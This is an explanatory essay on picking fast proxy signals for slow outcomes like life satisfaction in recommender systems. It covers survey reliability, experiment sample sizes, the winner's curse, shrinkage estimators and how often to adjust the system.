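# Choosing feedback signals when the outcome changes slowly and the system changes fast

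## The problem: fast adjustment and a slow outcome

A feedback signal is a measurement that someone uses to decide how to adjust a system. A thermostat uses room temperature, which is what the owner cares about and which responds to heating within minutes. Many systems have no signal with both advantages. A hospital can change its discharge procedure overnight, but it has to wait a year to measure one-year survival. The people in charge must either wait for the outcome or use a faster measurement, and both choices are risky. Statisticians, control engineers, well-being researchers and the staff of online platforms have worked on this problem, mostly separately.

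Recommender systems, the algorithms that select and personalise what people see on social media, streaming services and news sites, are a good place to study this problem. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) lists optimisation for long-term outcomes among the field's open problems. A company that runs a recommendation feed might use an algorithm to adjust the weights that rank the items every night. The company wants its users to be more satisfied with their lives, so it asks random samples of them to rate their satisfaction from 0 to 10. Those ratings may take months to respond to any one change, and by then the algorithm will have adjusted the weights many more times.

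The slow outcome here is life satisfaction, which the company wants to improve and which responds over months or years. A fast signal is something the company can measure within hours or weeks and steer by instead, such as clicks, minutes watched or return visits. People in the industry often call it a proxy metric. The optimiser is whatever adjusts the feed to raise a signal, whether the nightly algorithm, a team running tests or a manager with a target.

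To learn what a change does, the company runs an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to the changed or the unchanged feed. The treatment effect is the difference the change makes, which the company can only estimate. Suppose 10,000 users on each version answer the survey, and the new feed averages 7.05 and the old one 7.00. Some of that 0.05-point gap is sampling error, the part due to which users happened to land in each group. If individual answers have a standard deviation (SD, a measure of typical spread) of 2 points, the standard error of the gap is √(2²/10,000 + 2²/10,000), or about 0.028. The data are compatible with a true effect anywhere from just below zero to about 0.1.

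*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the working knowledge of experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, and a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. Companies review their long-term business goals quarterly or annually. The experts agreed that they could not run ordinary experiments long enough to observe those goals directly, so they extrapolate from short-term results.

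### The pace-layer argument

The clearest statement of the problem for well-being comes from design research. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023) lists pace among the difficulties of designing AI systems that improve people's lives. Life satisfaction changes little from week to week, while optimisation runs in fast cycles, so information about effects on well-being comes too late for the cycle that needs it. Van der Maden and colleagues concede that life satisfaction may seem stable partly because of the instruments psychologists use, but think the argument still holds. They call this mismatch a fundamental constraint and expect neither speed to change much. *Developing and Evaluating a Design Method for Positive Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the same constraint among the difficulties of optimising for well-being.

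The "pace layers" of Stewart Brand, the American writer who created the *Whole Earth Catalog*, illustrate the mismatch. In a 1999 book, Brand divided a civilisation into six layers that change at different speeds. From fastest to slowest, they are fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. The fast layers innovate and the slow ones stabilise. In *Pace Layers Thinking*, a public discussion of the idea, Saffo and Brand (2015) argued that friction between the layers keeps the whole balanced. Brand also called the diagram "a data free document", and it is useful mainly as vocabulary because it gives no estimate of how fast anything moves.

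Brand considers a difference in speed healthy because the slow layers sustain and restrain the quick ones, but life satisfaction doesn't restrain a ranking algorithm in this way. If users' satisfaction drifts down over a year, the nightly re-tuning continues unchanged unless the decline drives people off the platform or somebody measures it and acts. Someone therefore has to build the restraint, and van der Maden and colleagues propose doing so by adding a layer of measurement between the platform's behavioural data and well-being. For instance, a video service could ask users how satisfied they are with their viewing habits overall, including the effect on their sleep and longer-term goals.

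Van der Maden and colleagues' best observation may be that algorithms are only part of the problem. Managers and designers also work in optimisation cycles, and slowing down the software would not change those. A company that ties executives' goals to user well-being may see no progress within a quarterly reporting period, while shareholders expect visible results. They give the example of a firm that disbands its well-being taskforce before the work has had time to show an effect.

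*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which came out of an industry workshop, divides these nested cycles into four levels at which a platform can maximise something. The ranking function scores individual items by, for example, the predicted chance of a click. Teams decide whether to launch a feature based on tests that typically last one or two weeks. They also set goals over 6 to 12 months and check them against a group of users who never received the new features. At the top level, the company has its own targets, such as daily users or revenue. A firm can therefore pursue a long-term goal at one level and undercut it at another, and the claim that "the platform optimises for engagement" is too vague to assess without knowing the level.

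### Can a fast optimiser serve only momentary pleasure?

Van der Maden and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the mismatch. They write that, from the algorithm's perspective, "the best it can do" is to optimise for hedonic well-being, which they describe as momentary pleasure. The goal also includes eudaimonic well-being, which they describe as long-term. They give the example of a viewer who enjoys one more episode at midnight and regrets it in a meeting the next morning.

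An optimiser raises whatever number its operator supplies, and the operator of a system that runs every night can still supply a measure of something other than pleasure. The difference in pace would force the operator to use a measure of pleasure only if every signal available in time reflected just the user's response in the moment. That is an empirical claim, and it is false for at least one large system.

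Spotify wanted its podcast recommender to suggest shows that listeners would keep returning to over two months. Its existing model learned about a show only from people who had discovered it at least 60 days earlier, so it could not tell good new releases from poor ones. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) built a model that updates its forecast of the 60-day total with each day of listening, using the complete histories of older shows to judge what the first days imply. Both models are refit on the same regular schedule, for example daily. In an A/B test on a shelf of podcast recommendations, the new model raised active listening days per recommendation shown, counted over 60 days, by more than 50% for recently released shows and by 7% across all shows. The number of new shows users discovered per recommendation, a short-term measure, fell slightly across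 the whole shelf.

That success depended on the choice of signal. In simulations on Spotify data, Zhang and colleagues also tried an algorithm that learned only from whether a listener came back the day after discovering a show, and its accumulated losses showed no sign of levelling off.

This result carries over only partly to life satisfaction. Sixty days of listening is a sum of daily amounts, which Spotify logs as they happen. Nobody records life satisfaction day by day, and most of what affects it (work, health, a breakup) lies outside any platform. The result refutes the general principle that fast adjustment can serve only fast goals, but it does not give the feed's operator a fast signal for life satisfaction.

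A simpler approach uses signals that arrive often, even though each one describes an earlier period. Suppose the operator asks each user a question 30 days after a change reaches them. Each answer concerns the past month, but if changes reach different users on different days, answers arrive daily. The nightly algorithm can use them, though it will always be learning about the feed of a month ago. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) suggests a question of this kind, in which people see a summary of their past month's use, have time to reflect, and then say how well it matches their goals. The intermediate layer that van der Maden and colleagues propose would do something similar, which is evidence against the strong reading of their claim.

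Pairing "hedonic" with fast and "eudaimonic" with slow causes further confusion. Earlier in the same paper, van der Maden and colleagues follow the standard psychological model and place life satisfaction in the hedonic tradition, together with the presence of positive emotion and the absence of negative emotion. But life satisfaction is also their example of something slow. So a hedonic quantity can be slow, and a person can make a eudaimonic judgment, such as whether an hour was worth spending, the same evening. For choosing signals, the philosophical category matters less than when the information arrives and how well it predicts the outcome.

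The claim is too favorable to existing systems in one respect, because clicks and minutes watched do not reliably measure even pleasure. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 statement by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, that people engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what the platform allows, even when they say afterwards that they do not like it.

A weaker version of the argument is easier to defend. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make this argument about AI assistants, which developers train partly on raters' choices between candidate answers. Raters judge an answer immediately, but its effect on someone's marriage or career appears weeks later, if anyone observes it at all. With longer delays, feedback becomes sparse and noisy, and training drifts towards whatever signal is frequent and available. Developers can resist this pull towards momentary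 approval, though doing so has drawbacks. Anderson and colleagues therefore ask companies to offer a mode trained and evaluated on delayed outcomes such as regret and progress towards goals.

Existing evidence suggests that changing a feed may not move life satisfaction by a useful amount. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically shift broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 SD after one to six months. With the assumed SD of 2 points, that is less than 0.1 points on the 0-to-10 scale. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to re-rank Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for six months, with 9,386 participants across five alternative algorithms and a control group. They found a small reduction in hostility between supporters of opposing parties and no effect on well-being. Neither finding rules out a benefit.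 The experiment could not change the feeds on people's phones, and its designers chose most of the algorithms to reduce polarisation. But the operator should plan to look for effects of a tenth of a point or less.

### Three failures

With effects that small, the first danger is reacting to noise. Suppose the operator surveys a fresh sample of 1,000 users each day and compares today's average with yesterday's. The standard error of that comparison is about 0.09 points. A real improvement of 0.1 points spread over six months is less than 0.0006 points a day, so the noise is about 160 times the daily improvement. An operator who reverses last night's change whenever the average dips is reacting to which users happened to answer. Facebook staff wrote in a 2020 internal document, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, that measures from the company's surveys of users' attitudes towards it were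 "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

Even with perfect measurement, the operator could over-correct, because effects arrive late. The operator makes a change, sees little after a month, makes a bigger one, and then gets the effects of both. Sigerson and colleagues report that when social media platforms change their ranking, the effect on daily users can take around a month to reach half its final size. If it builds up along a simple exponential curve, a one-week test captures about 15% of the final effect. Life satisfaction may well respond more slowly. The managers who disbanded the taskforce too early also mistook a late effect for no effect, but they stopped instead of doing more.

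Steering by a quick and precise signal, such as minutes watched, avoids both problems but allows a third failure, in which the signal stops tracking the outcome. Facebook once ranked the feed for a random group of users with fewer of the terms that push down clickbait and other low-quality items. After a month these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more items, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. A bigger sample at one month would only have made the staff more certain of a conclusion that later proved wrong.

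How often such reversals happen depends on which measures are compared. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe thought they were rare, and an analysis of 200 A/B tests at Netflix found that the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of cases. Those comparisons were between early and later business metrics, mostly measures of use, so the 95% figure gives the operator of the feed very little evidence about how often minutes watched and life satisfaction rise and fall together.

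The three failures need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse. Averaging the survey over more weeks reduces noise but makes the reading older, which makes over-correction more likely unless the operator also adjusts less sharply. A fast behavioural signal removes the delay and most of the noise, but it may lead the operator to adjust in the wrong direction.

### The order of decisions

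An operator does best to start by finding out how quickly average life satisfaction responds to any change and how much of the variation in survey answers is error. Those two facts determine the smallest effect worth looking for, and then help the operator decide how often to adjust the feed and by how much. If a quarterly adjustment based on the survey alone is enough, the operator needs no substitute for the survey and avoids the third failure.

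Usually it is not enough, and then the operator has to judge which fast signals can stand in for life satisfaction, and under what conditions. Past experiments can help to choose and weight them. Early measurements of the outcome, and questions that users answer later, may be better candidates than clicks. The operator must also keep checking a signal once it is in use, because a measure that predicted satisfaction last year may stop doing so after a year of nightly optimisation. The operator should therefore decide before launch how many users to keep on the old feed, and for how long, because nobody can assemble that comparison group afterwards.

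## Measuring how slowly the outcome moves and how noisy it is

The operator of the feed needs to know how much error there is in people's answers, how quickly average life satisfaction responds, what moves the average other than changes in people's lives, and how large an effect a new feed could plausibly have. Survey researchers have good estimates of the error. They know much less about how quickly the average responds, although this can change the cost of an experiment a hundredfold.

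### How much of an answer is error

The standard model treats each answer as the person's true level plus a random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences in true levels. If nobody's true level changes between two surveys and the errors are independent, the correlation between the two sets of answers equals the reliability. Researchers therefore estimate reliability by asking the same people the same question twice.

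Krueger and Schkade (2008), in *The reliability of subjective well-being measures*, interviewed 229 women on two Thursdays, two weeks apart. Their answers about life satisfaction correlated at 0.59 between the two interviews, and a measure of their feelings, taken from diaries of how they had spent their time, correlated at 0.64. Later estimates in *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* are a little higher, at about 0.67 for single questions and 0.80 for a five-question scale, with an average of 26.6 days between surveys.

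Almost all the disagreement between answers given a month apart seems to be error, not real change in people's lives. *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) describes a study in which interviewers asked about life satisfaction at the start and end of a one-hour interview. The two answers correlated at only 0.62, about the same as answers given a month apart. Both correlated equally well with what the same people had said in earlier years, so the questions in between had not made the second answer less accurate.

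This is a lot of error for an individual user. If answers have an SD of 2 points and a reliability of 0.65, the error has an SD of about 1.2 points for a single answer and about 1.7 points for the difference between two answers from the same person. The operator therefore learns almost nothing when a user moves from 7 to 8.

Measurement error affects averages much less. A question with no error would only reduce the SD from 2 points to 1.6, and the necessary sample by about a third, because most of the variation is real differences between people. The operator can remove some of those differences by also surveying the same users before the change. If users' earlier and later answers correlate at 0.6, adjusting for the earlier ones removes 0.6², or 36%, of the variance. This reduces the sample about as much as a question with no error would, but the operator has to get everyone to answer twice.

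Over years, real change matters too. *How stable is happiness?* (Lucas and Donnellan, 2007) used two national panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, to split the variation in life satisfaction into three parts. Between 34% and 38% of the variation was permanent, 29% to 34% changed slowly, and the remaining third or so was specific to the occasion. The study estimated these shares from how correlations between answers decline as the gap between surveys grows. Suppose the permanent part is 36%, the slow part is 32%, and the slow part correlates at 0.9 with itself a year later. Answers one year apart would then correlate at 0.65, six years apart at 0.53 and twenty years apart at 0.40, and the correlation would never fall below 0.36.

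The part specific to the occasion mixes error with real but short-lived ups and downs. In *Estimating the Reliability of Single-Item Life Satisfaction Measures*, Lucas and Donnellan (2012) used questions about particular areas of life to separate the two in four panels with more than 68,000 people. If all of someone's answers rise together on one occasion, the rise is probably real. Their reliability estimates rose by 16% on average, to about 0.75 according to Lucas. This is little help to an operator looking for lasting effects, because a user's unusually good week obscures the effect of the feed much as an error would.

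These correlations show how long differences between people last, given everything that happens to those people. They don't show the response time, since a change to the feed could raise everybody's satisfaction by 0.1 points within a month without changing the correlations. Only an experiment that follows people over time can show how fast the average responds.

### When the questionnaire moves the average

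A larger sample reduces random error but not an error that everyone shares. In the best-known case, the polling company Gallup began interviewing 1,000 American adults a day in January 2008, asking them to rate their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. In *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans* (2012), the economist Angus Deaton used three years of these interviews, about a million in all, to study how the crisis affected these ratings.

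The raw averages were higher at the end of 2010 than at the start of 2008, although unemployment had doubled, and their largest jump came on 6 April 2009, a day with no event that could explain it. Both oddities came from changes to the questionnaire. Gallup had been asking about politics immediately before the ladder question. In January 2009 it dropped the political questions for a random half of its respondents, and the people who still heard them placed themselves about 0.6 of a rung lower. On 6 April Gallup added a question about the respondent's personal life between the political questions and the ladder question, and the gap fell below 0.1.

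Deaton also estimated how much the crisis should have lowered the average ladder score. Unemployed people scored about 0.8 of a rung below full-time employees, and people with higher incomes scored higher, so a five-point rise in unemployment and a 5% fall in income should lower the national average by 0.06. The corrected average fell by 0.08, from 7.07 in January 2008 to 6.99 in December 2010. The political questions had ten times the predicted effect of the crisis. About three-quarters of the population would have had to lose their jobs for unemployment to lower the average as much. The mood when the stock market bottomed in early 2009 was worse than comparing the start and end suggests, but Deaton judged that the question effect was much larger than even that drop.

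Gallup had no unaffected answers from 2008, so Deaton had to reconstruct them for the corrected series from later interview answers about people's standard of living. The political questions had affected those answers too, even though they came about 16 questions later. People who heard the political questions were 3.6 percentage points less likely to say they were satisfied with their standard of living. Deaton adjusted for this as well, so a movement of 0.08 in the corrected series depends partly on his adjustments.

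Lucas thinks Deaton's result is an exception. Nine larger replications found that a passing mood affected life satisfaction ratings less than a tenth as much as in early experiments, which had reported large effects but averaged 11 participants per condition. Another study, of almost a million Americans, found no sign that the weather on the day of the interview affected their answers. Lucas's review makes it reasonable to trust a well-placed question, but question placement in Gallup's ordinary commercial questionnaire distorted a year of data before anyone corrected it.

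An A/B test protects against most of this because both groups answer the same questionnaire and any shared distortion cancels out, but comparisons over time lack that protection. An A/B test could still mislead if the survey appears inside the feed, because the posts above it may affect answers as Gallup's political questions did. A new ranking that shows less political news could then raise reported satisfaction without improving anyone's life. Asking by email on a different day, after a neutral question about the person's own life, would reduce that risk.

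### Changes in the scale and changes in the person

Two people with equally good lives may give different ratings because one puts every answer a point higher than the other or avoids the ends of the scale. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) measured this habit with calibration questions, which have the same objective answer for everyone, so any difference between answers reflects how people use the scale. Among about 3,350 online workers, the differences were substantial and correlated with demographic characteristics. Random assignment gives both versions of the feed a similar mix of habits. Tracking a company's overall average does not control for these habits, so if the company gains many users in a country where people rarely answer 9 or 10, the average falls although nobody has become less satisfied.

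The steps of the scale may also be unequal, so that moving from 4 to 5 means more, or less, than moving from 8 to 9. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) found mild departures from equal steps in its experiments, then re-estimated more than 40,000 results from over 80 economics papers to see which would hold up under such departures. The direction of the effects was very robust, but their relative sizes were unreliable. The operator can therefore put some trust in a finding that a feed raises satisfaction, but much less in a claim that one feature helps twice as much as another, especially if the two affect users at different points on the scale.

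A person's own scale can shift as well. After a good year, someone may expect more of life and so still rate it 7. *Scale norming undermines the use of life satisfaction for charity evaluation*, a post on a forum about effective giving, describes a check in which people re-rate their past using their current scale. Someone who answers 7 today might say that last year's 7 was really a 5. The check relies on memory, so it is better for detecting that a scale may have shifted than for correcting the scores.

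Adaptation is different because the person really gets used to the new situation. *Resilience of self-reported life satisfaction* (Kubiszewski, Zakariyya and colleagues, 2020) examines set-point theory, which holds that people return to a certain level of satisfaction even after major life events. Lucas and Donnellan's slowly changing third counts against a strict version of the theory. But emotions do seem to adapt. In Deaton's data, as many people reported smiling and happiness at the end of 2010 as at the start of 2008, although incomes and employment were still depressed. Worry and stress had nearly returned to their old levels.

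Deaton accepts the economist Amartya Sen's objection to relying on such measures, which is that people can learn to be content with very little while remaining just as deprived. A recovery in the ratings is therefore weak evidence that a harm has gone away, because users may still be losing sleep over the new feed and have got used to it.

### How large an effect to expect

Experiments that took people off a platform altogether are the best guide to how large an effect could be. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these, which recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election, all of whom used the platform for at least 15 minutes a day. A random 27% were offered $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the others received $25 to stay off for only the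 first week. The comparison therefore measures the effect of five additional weeks off the platform.

The study measured emotional state, not life satisfaction. Participants said how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and the researchers combined the three answers into an index. Leaving Facebook improved the index by 0.060 SD and leaving Instagram by 0.041 SD, but the Instagram result no longer met the study's own threshold for statistical significance after Allcott and colleagues adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested. The average improvement was equivalent to 3.8% of people moving from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". Psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by 0.27 SD on average, according to a review of 419 trials that Allcott and colleagues cite.

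Seven earlier experiments had found larger effects, averaging 0.11 SD when weighted by precision. The effects ranged from 0.02 SD in a study of 151 people to 0.47 SD in one of 140. None of the experiments had more than 2,000 participants, and their estimates were on average 4.6 times less precise than the new Facebook estimate.

An operator can reasonably start by assuming that a change in ranking will do less than removing the whole platform, but this is not a strict limit. A much better feed could in principle do more good than no feed, and the experiment largely compared one app with another. Participants who left Instagram spent all the time they gained on other apps, and those who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way. The average also hides differences between users. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 SD, although the researchers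 had not planned that comparison in advance.

We don't know how far the result carries over to life satisfaction. Emotions respond to circumstances within days, but life satisfaction may respond more slowly. Deaton found that Americans felt better at weekends, while their ladder scores hardly varied over the week. So an effect on life satisfaction could be smaller than 0.06 SD after five weeks and still be growing. Allcott and colleagues estimated the emotional effect from a single survey, which began as the deactivation ended, so we can't tell from their estimates whether even that effect was growing or fading.

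Observational data is no substitute for a randomized experiment. Allcott and colleagues also estimated the effects from their own data without using the random assignment, by comparing heavier with lighter users and by following the same people over time. These estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. A platform that correlates its usage logs with satisfaction surveys should expect the same kinds of errors.

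### How many people, and for how long

A standard formula turns the size of an effect into the number of people needed to detect it. Suppose each group has n people and the effect is d, measured in SDs. The standard error of the difference is √(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level calls a result significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a real effect to pass that test 80% of the time, it has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, so d = 2.8 × √(2/n). Solving for n gives

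n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d².

Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, or 0.1 points on the 0-to-10 scale, requires about 6,300 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.005 SD requires about 628,000 per group, because an effect one-tenth the size needs a hundred times the sample.

The formula also casts doubt on the largest of the early estimates. An experiment with 140 people, split evenly, has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least 0.47 SD, which is what that study reported. If the true effect is small, a small experiment can reach significance only by overestimating it.

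All this assumes that the effect has fully arrived by the time of the survey. A simple model of a gradual response is

effect(t) = D(1 − e^(−t/T)),

where D is the final effect, t is the time since the change and T sets the speed. After time T, 63% of the effect is visible. Nobody has established T for the effect of a feed on life satisfaction, so the 26 weeks used here are only an illustration. With that value, half of the effect appears after 18 weeks and 90% after 60 weeks.

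A two-week test then captures 1 − e^(−2/26), or about 7.4%, of the final effect. Because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, the test needs about 180 times as many people as one that measures the full effect. For a final effect of 0.05 SD, the requirements are as follows.

| Time of the survey | Share of final effect visible | Visible effect (SD) | People per group |
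|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 7.4% | 0.0037 | 1,145,000 |
| 4 weeks | 14% | 0.0071 | 309,000 |
| 13 weeks | 39% | 0.020 | 41,000 |
| 26 weeks | 63% | 0.032 | 16,000 |
| 52 weeks | 86% | 0.043 | 8,400 |
| 104 weeks | 98% | 0.049 | 6,500 |

Early on, the effect grows almost in a straight line, so doubling the length of the test cuts the required sample to roughly a quarter. After a year, extending the test reduces the sample only a little. Most companies could not recruit enough people for a two-week test. About 6% of the Facebook users who saw the invitation to the deactivation study clicked on it. At that rate, a two-week test would need some 36 million invitations, even if everyone who clicked answered.

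A two-week test also can't estimate D and T separately, however large the sample. The visible effect after so short a time is close to D × t/T, so only the ratio of D to T can be estimated. At two weeks, a final effect of 0.05 SD with a T of 26 weeks looks the same as a final effect of 0.1 SD with a T of 52 weeks. A tiny effect that arrives at once and never grows looks the same too.

Other effects shrink over time. Suppose a redesign pleases users by 0.05 SD at first, but the effect decays as e^(−t/8), with t in weeks, as they adapt. At two weeks it is still 0.039 SD, which a test with about 10,000 people per group can detect. At six months it is 0.002 SD, too small for practically any experiment to detect. A two-week test therefore needs about 110 times as many people to detect the effect that lasts as the one that disappears. A company that launches whatever passes a two-week test will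 favor changes whose benefits fade and reject those whose benefits grow slowly, even if it measures life satisfaction itself.

To distinguish the two patterns, the operator has to survey the same randomly assigned groups on several widely spaced dates. Trials of online happiness exercises provide a model. *Understanding Long-Term Trajectories in Web-Based Happiness Interventions* uses data from two trials that measured life satisfaction weekly during the programme and again 1, 3, 6 and 12 months afterwards. For the feed, surveys at 13 and 52 weeks would be a reasonable minimum. In the slow example, the effect grows by about 0.024 SD between those dates. If each person's two answers correlate at 0.65, detecting that growth takes about 20,000 people per group who answer both times. The operator can reduce that number by testing the largest change to the feed that is safe to make, because doubling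 the effect cuts the required sample to a quarter.

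## How quickly to adjust without chasing noise

Because life satisfaction surveys are slow, the operator will want to test several changes at once and keep the best one. Picking the best-looking result introduces a bias even if every test is sound. Suppose the operator tries 20 variants of the feed, each in its own A/B test with about 2,200 users per group. Measured in SDs of life satisfaction, each estimate has a standard error of 0.03, while the variants' true effects average zero and have a standard deviation of only 0.01.

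The estimates vary because of both true effects and noise, so their standard deviation is √(0.01² + 0.03²), or 0.0316. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning variant's estimate averages about 0.059. But true effects account for only a tenth of the variance in the estimates (0.0001 out of 0.001), so on average only a tenth of the winner's lead is real, or about 0.006. A typical winner would still pass a significance test, because 0.059 is just over the threshold of 1.96 standard errors.

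Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that it affects any analysis that ranks options by estimated value. Even if each estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen option tends to be too high. With three equally good options, it is too high by an average of 0.85 standard errors, and with 30 by about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The bias shrinks as the differences between the options' true values grow, and this still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the simulation figures in their paper.

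The errors also add up. If the operator ran ten such rounds and summed the winners' estimates, it would report a gain of 0.59 SD, more than twice the average effect of psychological therapy, when users had actually gained about 0.06 SD.

Adding users to each variant helps more than adding variants. Testing 100 variants instead of 20, with the same group sizes, would raise the winner's true effect only from 0.006 to 0.008, but would raise its apparent effect to 0.079. Keeping 20 variants and giving each four times as many users would require fewer users in total, raise the true effect to 0.010, and lower the apparent effect to 0.034.

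### Shrinking the estimates

The remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average effect of similar changes, and to pull harder on noisier estimates. If true effects follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and an estimate has standard error s, the best guess at the true effect is

w × estimate + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²).

In the example w is 0.1, so the formula shrinks 0.059 to 0.006. When all the tests are the same size, shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) found in simulations that uncorrected averages were the best guide to which treatment to deploy, and that corrections mattered for predicting how well it would do. Of the 20 variants, the one with the largest true effect is worth 0.019 on average, so the operator loses about 0.013 by choosing on noisy data, and correcting the winner's estimate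 can't recover that loss.

Shrinkage can change the ranking of effects when tests differ in size. An estimate of 0.06 with a standard error of 0.03 shrinks to 0.006, while an estimate of 0.03 with a standard error of 0.01 shrinks to 0.015, so the second is the better choice even though its raw estimate is half as large.

The operator can estimate τ² from past tests by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the tests' estimates. This takes many tests when most of the variance is noise. If each test has a standard error of 0.03, it would take about 800 tests to estimate τ² with a standard error half its size. With nine times as many users in each test, 32 would be enough. A large platform has thousands of past tests with data on minutes watched, but it is unlikely to have hundreds with data on life satisfaction.

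The formula also assumes that no change has an effect far outside the usual range, so if a few do, it shrinks them too much. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) replaces τ² with (estimate² + τ²)/4, still assuming a mean of zero, so that very large estimates hardly shrink. In a test on 167 experiments that Meta had run twice, uniform shrinkage reduced the average gap between the first estimate and the repeat result by 12%, and the paper's version reduced it by 21%. The repeat results were noisy too, so the improvement measured against the true effects was probably larger.

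Because of this protection, the method of Mudd and colleagues corrects too little when the effects really are normal, as in the example with 20 variants. There it would shrink 0.059 only to 0.029, which is still five times too high. It would leave an estimate of 0.3 almost untouched, while uniform shrinkage would reduce it to 0.03. Uniform shrinkage seems safer for life satisfaction. Leaving Facebook altogether improved people's emotional state by only 0.06 SD, so an apparent gain of 0.3 from a ranking change is more likely to be a fluke or a data error than a real effect.

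### How good a result should be before launch

If the 20 changes are separate features, the operator can launch as many as look worthwhile. Scientific convention suggests launching only those with a p-value below 0.05. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, argue that a company trying to improve a metric should launch a change whenever its shrunken effect is positive. With a normal distribution of true effects, this means launching whenever

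estimate > −μs² / τ².

If past changes averaged zero, any positive estimate passes, which is the same as requiring a one-sided p-value below 0.5. In the example, assuming the effects add up, launching every change with a positive estimate would gain 0.025 SD in total, while launching only those that pass a one-sided test at 0.05 would gain 0.0075 SD. About 40% of the launches under the looser rule would do slight harm, but the gains from the others would outweigh it.

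That rule is sensitive to the average true effect of changes and to their cost. Sudijono and colleagues focus on cases where the average change does nothing or slight harm, which they consider realistic once a company has made the easy improvements. If the average true effect were −0.005 instead of zero, the threshold in the example would rise to 0.045, or 1.5 standard errors. If the average effect is zero but building and maintaining a feature costs as much as 0.002 SD of satisfaction is worth, the threshold rises to 0.02, because only a tenth of the estimate is likely to be real.

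A company can compare thresholds by applying them to its past experiments, but the winner's curse returns if it uses the same data to pick the winners and to add up their effects. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, note that adding more experiments doesn't remove this bias, because the bias depends on the number of users in each experiment. They instead split each experiment's users into several parts, choose a winner using all but one part, measure its effect on the part left out, and repeat for each part. They used this method on 123 past tests at Netflix. A new launch rule raised the estimated total return by 33%, and Netflix adopted it.

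### Correcting a system that was fine

Noise also misleads an operator who keeps adjusting a single setting. The quality-control statistician W. Edwards Deming illustrated this with a funnel. In the Deming Institute's version, someone drops marbles through the funnel onto a sheet of paper, trying to hit a target. The marbles scatter even when the aim is perfect.

Leaving the funnel alone gives the tightest scatter. Reshef explains in *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement* that moving the funnel after each drop to cancel the last miss keeps the scatter stable but makes it wider. Other rules are worse. If the funnel is placed over the spot where the last marble landed, it drifts away from the target, and after 100 drops the spread is ten times that of a fixed funnel.

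A milder adjuster might cancel only part of each miss. The gain, g, is the fraction of a measured error that the adjuster corrects at each step. Let x be the funnel's distance from the correct position, and let e be the random scatter, with variance σ². The marble lands at x + e, and the adjuster then moves the funnel to

x − g(x + e) = (1 − g)x − ge.

After many drops, the variance of x stops changing from one drop to the next. Calling it V gives V = (1 − g)²V + g²σ², so V = gσ²/(2 − g). Adding the scatter of the marble itself gives a total variance of

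σ² + V = 2σ² / (2 − g).

At a gain of 1 the variance doubles. At a gain of 0.2 it rises by 11%.

For the feed, the funnel's position corresponds to a ranking setting and the landing point to a survey reading. Suppose that every month the operator surveys 10,000 users on the current feed and 10,000 on an old version, and tries to keep the gap in satisfaction between them constant. Each reading of that gap has a standard error of 0.028 points. The survey error affects users only through the operator's reactions to it, which have variance V. If the operator fully corrects every reading, V equals σ², so users' actual satisfaction moves up and down by about 0.028 points. At a gain of 0.2, these swings are a third as large.

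### When the target moves

Deming's advice to leave the funnel alone holds only if the process is stable. *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment* (Macgregor, 1990) argues that stable processes are uncommon in the continuous process industries, where active control had worked very well for decades. A social media feed probably isn't stable either. Users' tastes and the available posts both change, so last year's best setting may be wrong today.

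A simple model of this is a random walk, in which the correct position moves each month by a random amount with variance rσ². The number r compares the drift with the noise in a reading. If the operator never adjusts, the error variance grows by rσ² every month without limit. With a constant gain it levels off at

V = σ²(g² + r) / (g(2 − g)).

The g² comes from reacting to noise and the r from falling behind the drift. Minimising V gives g² + rg − r = 0, so the best gain is

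g = (√(r² + 4r) − r) / 2.

For r = 0.01 this is about 0.095. The following figures show how much worse other gains would be.

| Gain | Error variance, as a multiple of σ² |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 0.095 | 0.105 |
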